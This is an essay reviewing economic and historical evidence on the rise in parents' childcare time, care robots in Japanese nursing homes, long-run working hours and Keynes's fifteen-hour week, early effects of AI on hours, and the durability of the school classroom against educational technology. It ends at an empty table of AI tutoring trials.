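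Children aged 3 to 12 spent 18 more hours a week with a parent in 1997 than in 1981, according to their own diaries. This is several times the increase in parents' diaries by that date, probably because being with a parent includes far more than being looked after by one. The children's diaries are therefore evidence that parents' care increased, but not of how much.

Smaller families could have raised or lowered childcare hours, since fewer children need less care in total but may each get more. Ramey and Ramey compared mothers whose children were similar in number and age, and still found an increase since 1975 of about four hours for those without a degree and eight for those with one. Childcare time also rose when they averaged it over all women, including those without children, so the increase did not simply come from people who disliked childcare no longer having children.

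The timing makes fear for children's safety a poor explanation for the rise in childcare time. The violent crime rate rose from 200 per 100,000 people in 1965 to 758 in 1991, while childcare time was flat or falling. It then fell to 467 by 2007, while childcare time rose. Fear may not follow crime, but parents in a 2007 poll also worried less than parents in 1987 about accidents, kidnapping, street drugs and bad friends.

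Enjoyment explains more of the increase in childcare time. People rated basic childcare below cooking in both 1985 and 2005, so there is no sign that it became more enjoyable. But parents have always liked playing with their children, and play makes up about a quarter of the increase. Daniel Sacks and Betsey Stevenson, who published a comment on the paper, also found that graduates spend 4.6 hours a week on childcare together with their spouse, compared with 2.5 hours for other parents. They thought this looked more like family life than college preparation.

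Real household income grew by 36 percent between 1975 and 2008, which would have added only 0.2 to 0.6 hours a week to the time parents spent on childcare, judging by how that time varies between richer and poorer parents. The economist Erik Hurst thought this test was flawed because its cleanest version includes only mothers without jobs, and so leaves out the effect of a husband's higher income allowing a mother to leave work.

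### Competition for college places

Ramey and Ramey's explanation is that parents were competing to get their children into good colleges. Between 1990 and 2005, the number of school leavers going on to college grew by 30 percent, while a group of ten elite universities enlarged their first-year classes by less than 13 percent.

In the model, each parent chooses *h*, the hours spent preparing one child, and colleges admit the best-prepared children first. Apart from the wage premium, which cancels out for parents with degrees, a child at a college of quality *q* gains *qh*, and the parent bears a burden *d*(*h*) that grows by more with each extra hour.

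While the top colleges have room for every graduate's child, graduates can get their children in fairly easily. Once there are more such children than places, graduates have to outdo one another. The hours needed for a top place rise to a level *H* at which winning one is no better for the parent than settling for the second tier:

*q*₁*H* − *d*(*H*) = *q*₂*h*₂ − *d*(*h*₂).

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the qualities of the two tiers, and *h*₂ is the time a parent would choose to spend if aiming for the second.

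Suppose *q*₁ = 2, *q*₂ = 1 and *d*(*h*) = *h*²/10. With plenty of places, parents aiming for the top tier would choose 10 hours a week and those aiming for the second tier would choose 5. When top places are scarce, *H* is 18.7 hours. Now suppose machines take over so many chores that childcare takes parents half as much effort as before, so *d*(*h*) = *h*²/20. Because all the competing parents can spare more time, *H* doubles to 37.3 hours, but the same number of children get in.

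Any further time saved on housework would also go into preparing children, because a child has to be ahead of other children and no fixed amount of preparation guarantees that. A household can, by contrast, decide that its shirts are clean enough. In the model, the extra preparation isn't all wasted, because it also makes children wealthier as adults. Real parents eventually run out of hours, and many never compete in this way.

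Ramey and Ramey built the model to explain the effect of a larger generation of applicants, and they tested it by comparing the United States with Canada, where universities are formally equal and extracurricular activities do not count for admission. Between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, childcare time rose by almost nine hours a week among American mothers with degrees, but by only one hour among Canadian mothers with degrees.

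This is the best evidence for the college admissions explanation, but that explanation does not account for all the Canadian figures. Canadian mothers with degrees started out doing seven hours a week more childcare than other mothers, and college admissions do not explain why that gap then shrank. Mothers without degrees added four to five hours in both countries, so something besides American college admissions must have contributed.

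Hurst's main objection is that a race for college places should show up more strongly among teenagers than among young children. In 2003–05, graduate mothers whose youngest child was under five did 9.4 hours a week more childcare than other mothers, but the difference was one hour when the youngest was a teenager. Ramey and Ramey reply that a family with a toddler often has older children too, and that surveys up to 2000 show the largest increase in care of "older or mixed-age children". But that category also includes toddlers looked after together with a sibling, so their reply doesn't settle the matter.

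Sacks and Stevenson estimated how much of the rise in mothers' childcare time competition for college could explain. Mothers do more childcare in states where that competition is stiffer. If the same relationship holds over time, the national increase in competition between 1992 and 2004 would have added about half an hour a week for mothers with degrees. Their childcare time rose by about eight hours a week between 1995 and 2004. The estimate may be too low, because families in South Dakota and Connecticut apply to the same Ivy League colleges, and comparing states misses the pressure they share. But even an effect several times larger would leave most of the rise unexplained.

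The suddenness of the rise suggests that parents were also reacting to one another. When every child plays in the park, no parent has to watch closely. Once most children are at football practice or at home with an adult, a child sent to the park alone finds it empty. Many parents might prefer the old arrangement, but no one parent can restore it. This coordination problem could have turned a modest push, from college admissions or anything else, into a large change within a few years.

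### Care robots in Japan

A Japanese book published in 2006 was titled *Robots Will Save Japan*. The next year, the government published a vision of 2025 in which robots were fully part of daily life. Officials later forecast a shortage of about 380,000 care workers by 2025. From 2015, some prefectures paid part of the cost when nursing homes bought robots.

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in one care home, which he calls Sakura, and published the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The home had 37 care staff and 80 residents with an average age of 89. During his stay it tried out a lifting machine called Hug, a furry robot seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper. Wright found that the machines gave staff more tasks and raised costs. In an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, he explained that somebody had to clean, store, update and move them,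 and that this work replaced time with residents.

Care staff rejected Hug, a lifting robot, more firmly than the other two robots, although it should have been the easiest to accept. According to Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, residents who could not stand needed lifting eight times a day, and 86 percent of the staff complained of back pain. The staff wanted to use their own hands, and one said the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage". They did accept other technology, keeping their notes on iPads and later adopting robot vacuum cleaners.

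Wright also spoke to managers and staff at several other homes that had bought robots, and learned that most had stopped using them within a few months. But he relied heavily on staff opinions. Hundt (2024) argues in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* that Wright's own descriptions of the residents suggest Paro did them more good than he or the carers recognised.

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, reached a much more favourable view from a 2017 survey of hundreds of nursing homes. Well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to keep their staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead. They instead used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise, which affected whether a home bought one but had little to do with how well it was run. They found that robots made it easier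 to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. An earlier version of the paper also found lower monthly pay for regular nurses, which they took as a sign of lighter work, though the nurses may not have seen the change as an improvement.

One weakness of the method is that the subsidies came from a wider fund for improving care, so a prefecture keen on robots might also have spent money on other things that helped homes keep staff. However, prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar before the scheme began.

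*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a later study by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston that followed homes over time, also found higher employment and better retention in homes that adopted robots. Staff there tied residents down less often, and fewer residents had pressure sores. Falls were more common in homes that used robots to help residents move about. These are associations in a small sample, so better management could still explain some of them.

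Much of the conflict with Wright comes from differences between the machines studied. In 2017, 26 percent of nursing homes used a robot, and 14.9 percent used one that monitors whether a resident has fallen or got out of bed, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021). Lee and colleagues found the strongest link with employment and retention for monitoring robots. Staff don't have to move a bed sensor into the room or lead group activities with it, and they still do the lifting and washing.

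The studies also measured different things. Wright observed how much work the staff did, while the surveys counted employees and asked whether they were hard to retain. A home whose robots create extra tasks might well hire more part-time staff, so both findings could be true of the same home. Neither found robots replacing carers, and Japan's minimum staffing ratios would limit such replacement anyway.

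The finding that retention was easier is harder to reconcile with Wright's account. One possible reason is that the 2017 survey would count a home that had tried robots and given up as a home without them, which would make the homes still using robots look better. Another is that a trial of a few months may be too short to show the benefits. In a facility that had used Hug for more than two years, carers' heart rates were lower during lifts with the machine, and they talked more with the people they were lifting.

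### Newer machines

Care technology has advanced since these surveys. Eggleston and colleagues describe systems that use AI to watch for accidents, support people with dementia and organise the staff's work. O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* that people were using robots to help them get around their homes. A researcher who studies care robots in Japan wrote in Asia Times that a big gap remained between staged demonstrations and everyday reality.

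These reports show that people are using or testing the machines, which is much weaker evidence than a measured effect on care. Even the 2026 version of Eggleston's study uses data from 2017. The study describes this as an advantage, because each robot then did one job. A home that installs AI today may change its monitoring, record-keeping and rotas together, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the staff.

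Childcare has its own measurement problem. If a child spends an hour talking to a chatbot while her father cooks, his diary shows only an hour of cooking. A trial of AI in either kind of care would need to record both the carer's hours, including time spent looking after the machine, and what the child or old person was doing meanwhile.

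## The length of the working week

*Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* (Ramey, 2010) reports that many scholars in the 1930s expected an age of leisure, and that some wrote about how to teach children to use it. In the best-known forecast, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. People would then share the little work that remained, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

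Keynes reasoned that growth would soon satisfy people's absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have. He admitted that the desire to be better off than other people might never be satisfied. He also assumed no important wars and no important increase in population.

Neither assumption held, but Keynes was right about income. In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2009) calculate that by 2005 American labour productivity was already 5.6 times its 1930 level, while leisure had grown by about 3 percent.

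### Hours since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, put together annual hours per worker for 14 countries. Six of them are shown here:

| Country | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 2,023 | 1,837 | 1,797 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
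| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Sweden | 3,436 | 2,745 | 2,152 | 2,009 | 1,683 | 1,645 |

The American working year shrank by almost 1,100 hours between 1870 and 1950, but by only 130 in the next fifty years. The figures before 1950 cover full-time production workers, while the later ones include part-timers, so part of the later fall comes from the spread of part-time jobs.

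More than half of the American decline before 1950 came between 1913 and 1929. In those years the average full-time week across the 14 countries fell from 57 hours to 48. Electricity, which American factories were adopting at the time, does not explain why countries at such different stages of industrial development all ended up with weeks of 45.5 to 49 hours. Huberman and Minns point to votes for working men, stronger unions and the eight-hour day, which the new International Labour Organization adopted as a common standard in 1919. Law does not fully explain the decline either, since the United States and Britain never ratified that standard and their hours fell just as far.

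By 1940 the typical American work schedule was five eight-hour days a week, according to Our World in Data. Later reductions in working time came mostly through holidays, leave and earlier retirement.

The Japanese research institute JILPT reprints newer figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026). Between 1985 and 2024, annual hours per worker fell by 5 percent in the United States (from 1,882 to 1,796), 10 percent in France, 20 percent in Germany (from 1,666 to 1,331) and 23 percent in Japan. They rose by 2 percent in Sweden. Most of the French decline came before 2000, and since then American hours have fallen faster than French, British or Swedish ones. The OECD warns that countries measure hours differently, so its figures are good for comparing trends but not levels.

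Even the German figure for 2024 works out at nearly 26 hours a week, averaged over all 52 weeks.

### Hours per person

Hours per worker can fall while a population works as much as ever, if more people take jobs. Ramey and Francis therefore estimated how all Americans aged 14 and over spent their time. They set aside 77 hours a week for sleep, meals and washing, assumed that commuting takes a tenth as long as work and school, and counted whatever was left as leisure. The table gives hours per week:

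| | 1900 | 1930 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 27.7 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 23.0 |
| School | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Home production | 22.8 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 22.2 |
| Commuting | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Leisure | 36.9 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 40.6 |

Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour week and imagined everyone sharing the remaining work, so hours per person are arguably the fairest test of his forecast. Americans already averaged only 24.5 hours a week in 1930, the year he published it. Seventy-five years later, the average had fallen by 1.5 hours, to 23.

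The average working week for all workers was 53 hours in 1900 and had dropped below 38 by 2005. The familiar figure of sixty hours in 1900 applies to manufacturing, which employed a fifth of workers. Farm workers averaged 46 hours a week over the year and government employees 36, and together they made up 40 percent of the workforce.

Among people aged 25 to 54, paid work rose slightly over the century, from 29.6 hours a week to 31.3. Men in this group did about 13 hours less and women 18 hours more. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 did 18 fewer hours of paid work and spent 18 more hours on school. People over 65 gained the most leisure, at 14 more hours a week.

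The gain in leisure looks much bigger over a lifetime. Ramey and Francis estimate that an American born in 1890 who reached 14 could expect about 96,000 hours of leisure after that age, and one born in 2000 about 143,000. Nearly all of the increase comes from living longer, because leisure's share of the lifetime rose only from 24 to 26 percent.

The early figures are uncertain, particularly for housework by people with jobs. When Ramey and Francis changed all their doubtful assumptions to make 1900 look as busy as possible, their estimate of leisure that year fell by three hours a week. The rise over the century would then be nearly seven hours a week instead of four, still far less than Keynes expected. Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* extends the series to 2023 for people aged 25 to 54 and finds perhaps three to four more hours of leisure a week than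 in 1900.

### Did leisure rise after 1965?

Aguiar and Hurst (2007) reached a much more cheerful conclusion in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, using time diaries. They found that between 1965 and 2003, American men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week by doing less paid work, and women gained four to eight by doing less housework. In an earlier version of the paper, they compared the gain to an extra five to ten weeks of holiday a year.

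Part of the disagreement comes from how lunch breaks were classified. The surveys of 1965, 1975 and 1985 recorded meals and breaks at work separately, and Aguiar and Hurst counted them as work. The 2003 survey put an ordinary lunch break under "eating and drinking", so their total for work excluded it. *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* (Ramey 2007) left out meals and breaks in every year, which reduced the fall in weekly paid work from 4.5 hours to 2.2. Raking leaves caused a similar but smaller problem. The older surveys treated it as home maintenance, but the 2003 survey did not separate it from gardening, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as leisure.

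Ramey was right to remove these clear inconsistencies. Her other changes are judgements about what counts as leisure. Some of Aguiar and Hurst's leisure measures include looking after children and other adults. Ramey moved basic care into home production, as in her work on housework, and pointed out that Americans in 1985 rated their enjoyment of childcare at 6.4 out of 10 and of their jobs at 7. She left playing with children and reading to them in leisure, since both scored well above 8. After all her corrections, men had gained one to four hours of leisure and women three to five.

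The size of the gain also depends on the dates chosen. The blog Crooked Timber (2007) pointed out that, on every one of Aguiar and Hurst's definitions, most of the gain came between 1965 and 1975, the decade when housework fell sharply. Most of their measures hardly changed after 1985. In Ramey and Francis's series, people aged 25 to 54 gained leisure until 1980 but had lost all of that gain by 2005. So leisure probably rose by a few hours after 1965, but the gain had mostly ended before home computers became common.

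### What people do with a higher wage

A pay rise has two opposing effects on how long people want to work. An hour off now costs more in lost wages, which is a reason to work longer (the substitution effect). But people are also richer and can afford more time off (the income effect).

Suppose a woman has 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure. She works 40 of them at $10 an hour and earns $400. Valuing each hour off at her wage, she always chooses leisure worth 60 percent of what she could earn in 100 hours. Now her wage doubles to $20.

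A tax of $400 a week, owed however much she works, would isolate the substitution effect. She could still have exactly her old income by working 40 hours, so in that sense she would be no richer, but each hour off would cost her twice as much in lost pay. The most she could have is $2,000 − $400 = $1,600. She would spend 60 percent of that, $960, on leisure, which buys 48 hours, and work 52. The substitution effect therefore adds 12 hours of work. Without the tax, she spends 60 percent of $2,000 on leisure, which buys 60 hours, and works 40. The income effect removes the same 12 hours, so her working week stays the same length even though her wage has doubled.

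For decades most economists who modelled growth assumed that people would keep working the same hours as their wages rose, because hours in the United States showed no trend after the Second World War. Keynes implicitly assumed a much stronger income effect.

Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that the economists had generalised from an exception. Across countries and over the long run, hours fall by a little under 0.5 percent a year, which Boppart and Krusell reckon adds up to about a halving over 150 years. They worked out which tastes would produce such a decline while the economy grew steadily, and found that the income effect has to be slightly stronger than the substitution effect. Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017) gave the resulting rule in a talk of the same name:

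hours next year ÷ hours this year = γ^(−ν)

Here γ is the annual growth factor of productivity, so γ = 1.02 means growth of 2 percent a year, and ν measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If ν is zero, hours never change. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year and hours fall by 0.45 percent a year, ν is about 0.23. A doubling of productivity then cuts a 40-hour week to 34 hours and raises income by 71 percent, so people take most of the gain as money.

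Full-time British workers averaged 47 hours a week in 1929. With the same ν, an eightfold rise in productivity would bring that down to about 29 hours. Productivity would have to rise about 150-fold to bring it down to Keynes's fifteen.

Huberman and Minns found some independent evidence of a weak income effect. In wage records from 1870 to 1900, men paid 10 percent more worked about 1 percent less, or about 35 minutes less a week. For 1970 to 2000, they found roughly half that effect in construction, manufacturing and mining, and almost none when they included services.

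The model describes the long decline well, but it takes people's tastes as given and doesn't explain the American plateau. Ramey and Francis instead read the American record as a sign that the two effects roughly cancel. In their figures, paid hours per person fell by only 0.18 percent a year between 1900 and 2005. Aguiar and Hurst find that Americans gained leisure as the country got richer, but that the least educated, whose wages were falling behind, gained the most. If the income effect were acting alone, the people whose pay rose fastest would have gained the most leisure.

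### Why Americans work longer than Germans

Ramey suggests two reasons why people did not take more of their gains as free time. Inventors kept producing new things people wanted to earn money for, above all medical treatments that prolong life. Work may also have become more pleasant as offices replaced factories, so people had less reason to escape it. Both ideas are plausible for rich countries in general, but neither easily explains why the German working year has shortened four times as much as the American one since 1985, since Germans could buy the same new products and moved into the same kinds of offices.

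Keynes made an exception for the wish to be better off than others, which could keep people at work however rich they get. The economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman proposed a related idea, that Americans work longer hours than Germans because working long hours to get promoted brings a bigger reward where pay is more unequal. Huberman and Minns tested the link between inequality and hours on the records from 1870 to 1900. In the United States and Canada, hours were longer where the gap between the highest and lowest wages in an occupation was wider. In Belgium, Denmark, Britain and Italy they were shorter, and in France, Germany and Sweden there was no clear relation. Inequality may help explain American hours, but its effect evidently varies between countries.

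An employer who pays fixed costs for each worker, such as training and health insurance, would rather have four people working fifty hours a week than five working forty. Insurance cannot be the main reason for long hours, though, because Canadians and Australians, whose governments insure them, worked nearly as long as Americans in 2000. Workers also have a reason to prefer fewer, longer days, since the journey to work takes as long for a short day as for a full one. Building on this, Huberman and Minns argue that people in the thinly populated New World lived closer to their jobs and so did not mind going in more often. In 1870 workers in the United States, Canada and Australia had a shorter week than Europeans, 58 hours against 66, but only seven days off a year against sixteen.

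They think later rules fixed the habit in place. European unemployment insurance paid people whose employers had temporarily cut their hours, while American, Canadian and Australian schemes excluded them. But these three countries have much in common besides low population density, so a comparison of 14 countries can hardly single it out as the cause.

Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that Europeans work less than Americans because high taxes leave them less of each extra hour's pay. He noted that the gap had not existed in the early 1970s. Huberman and Minns reply that Europeans were already cutting their hours faster than Americans before 1913, when taxes were low. They also report that by 1900 Germans had 18 days off a year and Americans five, which is good evidence that Europe's longer holidays predate its high taxes.

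Their reply is weaker where they compare countries at the same income. They find that Americans in 1910 worked many more hours a year than the French in 1950, but the eight-hour day arrived between those dates, and in 1950 Americans worked slightly less than the French. Sweden is better evidence against Prescott, because it has some of the highest taxes in the world and its working hours have risen since 1985.

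Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote attribute most of the gap to unions and labour regulation. The pattern of days off fits this explanation well, since European laws guarantee paid leave and US federal law does not. By 2000 Germans had 42.5 days of holiday a year and Americans had 20. Huberman and Minns calculate that this accounts for 45 percent of the difference in annual hours between the two countries.

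Huberman and Minns say that stronger unions were associated with a shorter working week after 1970, but the coefficient in their table is positive, which would mean a longer one. Their evidence on voting is a little clearer. In Belgium, universal male suffrage in 1893 led to a series of laws limiting hours, and by 1913 the working week had fallen from 67 hours to under 60.

Governments can change working hours quickly, as they did in the 1930s. France cut hours by law, and the US government pressed employers to share out the work. By 1938 the average full-time week was 39 hours in France and 37 in the United States. Both countries went back to longer weeks after the Second World War.

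It is hard to tell whether laws shorten hours or whether people who want more free time vote for such laws. Huberman and Minns lean towards the second view. Henning's *The Logic of Another Time and Place* (2019) uses the history of New Zealand to dispute their case against government action. Both views could be partly right, because getting shorter hours is a coordination problem. An employee who would give up some pay for six weeks' holiday can seldom arrange it alone, and may look lazy for asking.

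The gap between countries is the main evidence that institutions affect working hours. German and American firms use much the same machines and software, so technology cannot explain why hours fell by 20 percent in Germany and 5 percent in the United States.

### AI and working hours

AI has so far had no obvious effect on national averages of working hours. Between 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 2024, annual hours per worker went from 1,811 to 1,796 in the United States, from 1,340 to 1,331 in Germany and from 1,607 to 1,617 in Japan. But even the historical decline would be easy to miss over two years, because at Boppart and Krusell's rate a 40-hour week gets only about 11 minutes shorter each year.

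American working hours were also changing for reasons other than AI. Economist Writing Every Day reports a study in which the longest-working tenth of employees worked at least 50 hours a week in 2019 and at least 45 in 2022, while the median stayed at 40. Anyone who compared 2019 with 2024 could easily mistake this earlier change for an effect of AI.

Early evidence points towards longer working hours. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) reports Jiang and co-authors' (2025) finding that people in jobs more exposed to generative AI work longer and may have less leisure. The substitution effect would produce this result if AI makes an hour of work more valuable. Employers may also expect more output, much as housewives with washing machines washed more sheets. Simple comparisons of users with non-users would not show whether AI lengthens hours, because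 the two groups differ. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that younger and less experienced workers were more likely to use ChatGPT, and women and lower earners less likely.

Blank and colleagues studied AI use at home with browsing records from more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, the researchers predicted adoption from the share of each household's 2021 browsing that was on sites used for tasks a chatbot could do. Adoption raised leisure browsing about four and a half times and left the time spent on useful tasks, such as studying or looking for a job, unchanged. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT roughly doubled people's efficiency at those tasks and freed time for leisure.

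That conclusion depends heavily on their model. If people spent as long as before on useful tasks online, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced time on a phone or something offline, such as reading or sleep. The records cover neither, so they cannot show whether these households had more free time or only spent more of it at the computer.

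## The school classroom

In most schools, one teacher takes a group of children of about the same age through a timetable of separate subjects and grades them. American towns began organizing schools this way in the nineteenth century, before they had electricity. The historian Larry Cuban, who ran a school district in the 1980s, recalls in *How Two Scholars Wrote "Tinkering toward Utopia"* (2011) that the high-school classrooms he visited seemed very similar to those he had sat in during the late 1940s.

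The classroom has lasted as an institution. Its arrangement stayed the same even as American teenagers came to spend far more of their week on school over the twentieth century, and even though many pupils in rich countries now do their work on a computer. The people who predicted otherwise mostly expected a new machine to replace the textbook, the lesson or the teacher.

### The grammar of schooling

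David Tyack and William Tobin named this arrangement in a 1994 article, "The 'Grammar' of Schooling". They meant that people follow the rules of school much as they follow the rules of their language, usually without noticing them. Reformers have tried to break these rules many times. NCEE's *The Grammar of Schooling* lists some of the attempts Tyack and Tobin described, including schools without year groups, lessons of varying length, classes of varying size, merged subjects, and teachers working in teams. Most of these attempts did not last long.

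One of Tyack and Tobin's cases is the Dalton Plan of the 1920s. Pupils signed monthly contracts for their work and did it at their own pace, moving between subject rooms without bells. Most of the schools that tried it went back to ordinary lessons. The Carnegie unit, which has measured high-school courses by hours spent in class since 1906, is still in use. Tyack and Tobin thought such rules lasted because they arrived early, while school systems were still growing, and had powerful sponsors. Parents, teachers and colleges then came to see them as part of what makes a "real school". Later reforms gave teachers more work and depended on a few enthusiasts, who got tired or left.

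Schools keep subjects and grades partly because of a coordination problem. If one school abolishes them alone, colleges cannot easily interpret its pupils' records, even if all schools would be better off abolishing them together.

Other historians think the picture of constant failure is too bleak. *Why Reform Sometimes Succeeds* (Cohen and Mehta, 2017) argues that reforms have lasted when they fitted prevailing values, had strong public support and came with the training and materials teachers needed. More ambitious kinds of teaching failed across whole school systems but survived in protected niches. *Limits on the Impact of Educational Reform* (Labaree, 2022) explains a similar distinction that Cuban drew in 1988. Reformers had changed the edges of schooling, such as vocational and special education, much more often than the academic programme for ordinary children.

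### Film, radio, television and computers

Thomas Edison predicted in 1913 that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would change completely within ten years. He listed about 4,000 subjects to film and planned to rent sets of films to schools for eight dollars a week, which he pointed out was less than a teacher cost. *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces his statements to the original interviews. In 1922 he estimated that schoolbooks were about two percent efficient and thought film could reach 100 percent. By 1925 he admitted that film had become mainly entertainment and that educators had not responded, but he still expected textbooks to stop being the main means of teaching in another ten years.

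Edison was selling films, so his forecasts were also advertisements. In 1945 William Levenson, who ran the Cleveland schools' radio station, thought a portable radio receiver might one day be as common in classrooms as the blackboard.

In *Teachers and Machines* (1986), Cuban found that most teachers used film, radio and television only occasionally, to supplement lessons they would have taught anyway. Projectors were scarce and broke down, and films rarely matched what the class was doing that week. Textbooks and blackboards were always there and worked whenever the teacher wanted them. Cuban thought this was a sensible choice for teachers who had to keep thirty children in order and get through a syllabus.

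American Samoa went furthest in teaching by television. From 1964 its government made broadcast lessons the core of primary teaching, and classroom teachers followed up on them. Within about a decade, teachers had taken back control of the lessons and were using television as a supplement.

Computers should have been easier to fit into the classroom, since a pupil can use one at any time and at any speed. For *Oversold and Underused* (2001), Cuban studied schools in Silicon Valley, where computers were plentiful and many parents worked in the industry. Most teachers used computers at home to prepare lessons but seldom or never in class, and pupils mainly used them to type up assignments. But Cuban was writing only a few years after schools had gone online, and the electric motor took much longer than that to change factories.

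### Open online courses

From 2012, universities offered whole courses online, free to anyone. Supporters expected these "massive open online courses" (MOOCs) to transform higher education. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined six years of data from courses run by Harvard and MIT. Only about 3 percent of those who signed up in 2017–18 finished, down from nearly 6 percent three years earlier. Most learners never came back after their first year, and almost all the growth was in the world's richest countries.

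Low completion rates make the courses look worse than they were. Signing up took a minute, and about half of the people who signed up never opened the course. Among those who paid for a certificate, 46 percent finished. The companies offering the courses noticed who was paying and turned to professional qualifications and online master's degrees, with admissions, deadlines and grades. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that existing institutions usually tame a new educational technology before it can disrupt them.

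### One Laptop per Child in Peru

One Laptop per Child, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2005, aimed to give poor children their own sturdy laptops. Governments paid about $200 for a machine its designers had promised for $100. Peru bought 902,000, more than any other country, and used a lottery to choose which poor rural schools got them first. The lottery makes Peru's program the best test so far of what happens when every child in a school gets a computer.

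Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, reported the early results from 318 primary schools. After 15 months, the schools with the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. Children in the programme used computers much more at school and at home, but scored no better in maths or language. They also showed some signs of better general reasoning, which the researchers called inconclusive.

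Schools might have needed more time to learn how to use the machines. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Laptops in the Long-Run* by following a separate group of 531 schools from the same lottery for ten years. In 2009, 296 of these schools received a laptop for every pupil, loaded with 39 programs and about 200 books but with no internet connection. Teachers were supposed to get 40 hours of training.

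Researchers usually measure effects on test scores in standard deviations. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. In Peru, second-grade scores from 2009 to 2016 did not improve in any year, and the data rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in maths or 0.03 in reading. The share of pupils moving up to the next grade each year fell by one percentage point, from about 87 percent.

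Children who attended these schools did no better in eighth grade and were no more likely to finish secondary school or go to university. The team's later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), reports that the share who finished primary school on time was 2.1 percentage points lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

A survey of 140 of the schools in 2013 suggests why so little happened. Teachers in schools with the programme were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, but were no better with computers. They used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than other teachers, who averaged 3.7 hours. Pupils' skill with that particular laptop improved by about 0.4 standard deviations, and they used it at home mostly for entertainment.

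The survey also shows a weakness in the long follow-up. The government started giving laptops to the comparison schools in 2011, and by 2019 those schools had 0.4 per pupil. The later years therefore compare pupils who had a laptop each with pupils who shared them. But the results were the same for the older pupils, who went through school when the difference in laptop access was largest.

Internet connections seem to have done more for Peruvian schools. Cueto and colleagues cite a study by Lakdawala and co-authors, who compared schools before and after they went online. Scores were 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 higher after five. This evidence is weaker because Peru did not choose the connected schools by lottery, but the slow growth would fit with schools having to reorganise first.

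### When the schools closed

In the spring of 2020 most of the world's schools closed, and teachers had to teach through screens. The Netherlands was well placed for this because it had fast home internet and closed its schools for only eight weeks. In *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) used national tests that about 350,000 primary pupils took just before and just after the closure. Compared with earlier years, pupils had fallen behind by about 0.08 standard deviations, or a fifth of a school year. That is about as long as the schools were closed, so the average child seems to have learned little or nothing at home. The loss was up to 60 percent larger among children whose parents had little education.

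Other countries did worse. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found an average loss of 0.14 standard deviations, about a third of a year's learning.

These losses are an unfair measure of what teaching through screens can do, because teachers had only days to prepare, families were frightened or ill, and many children shared a device or a room. It is more telling that nearly all schools went back to the classroom even after getting started was no longer an obstacle. By 2021 they had bought the equipment, and their teachers and pupils had practised with it for months.

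### AI tutors

Good human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, but it often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year, and the cost rises with wages. An AI tutor costs very little and, unlike earlier software, can answer a pupil's own questions.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) found 52 studies that could show cause and effect. Their results were mixed, and no study had yet established a lasting gain. Five recent trials show how widely the results vary.

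*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in remedial maths sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some year groups used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but no answers. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone used the company's chatbot in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI platform called Medly with British pupils revising science. At university level, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools that lecturers had designed for their own courses, and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that one large American university had built.

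| Trial | Students | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
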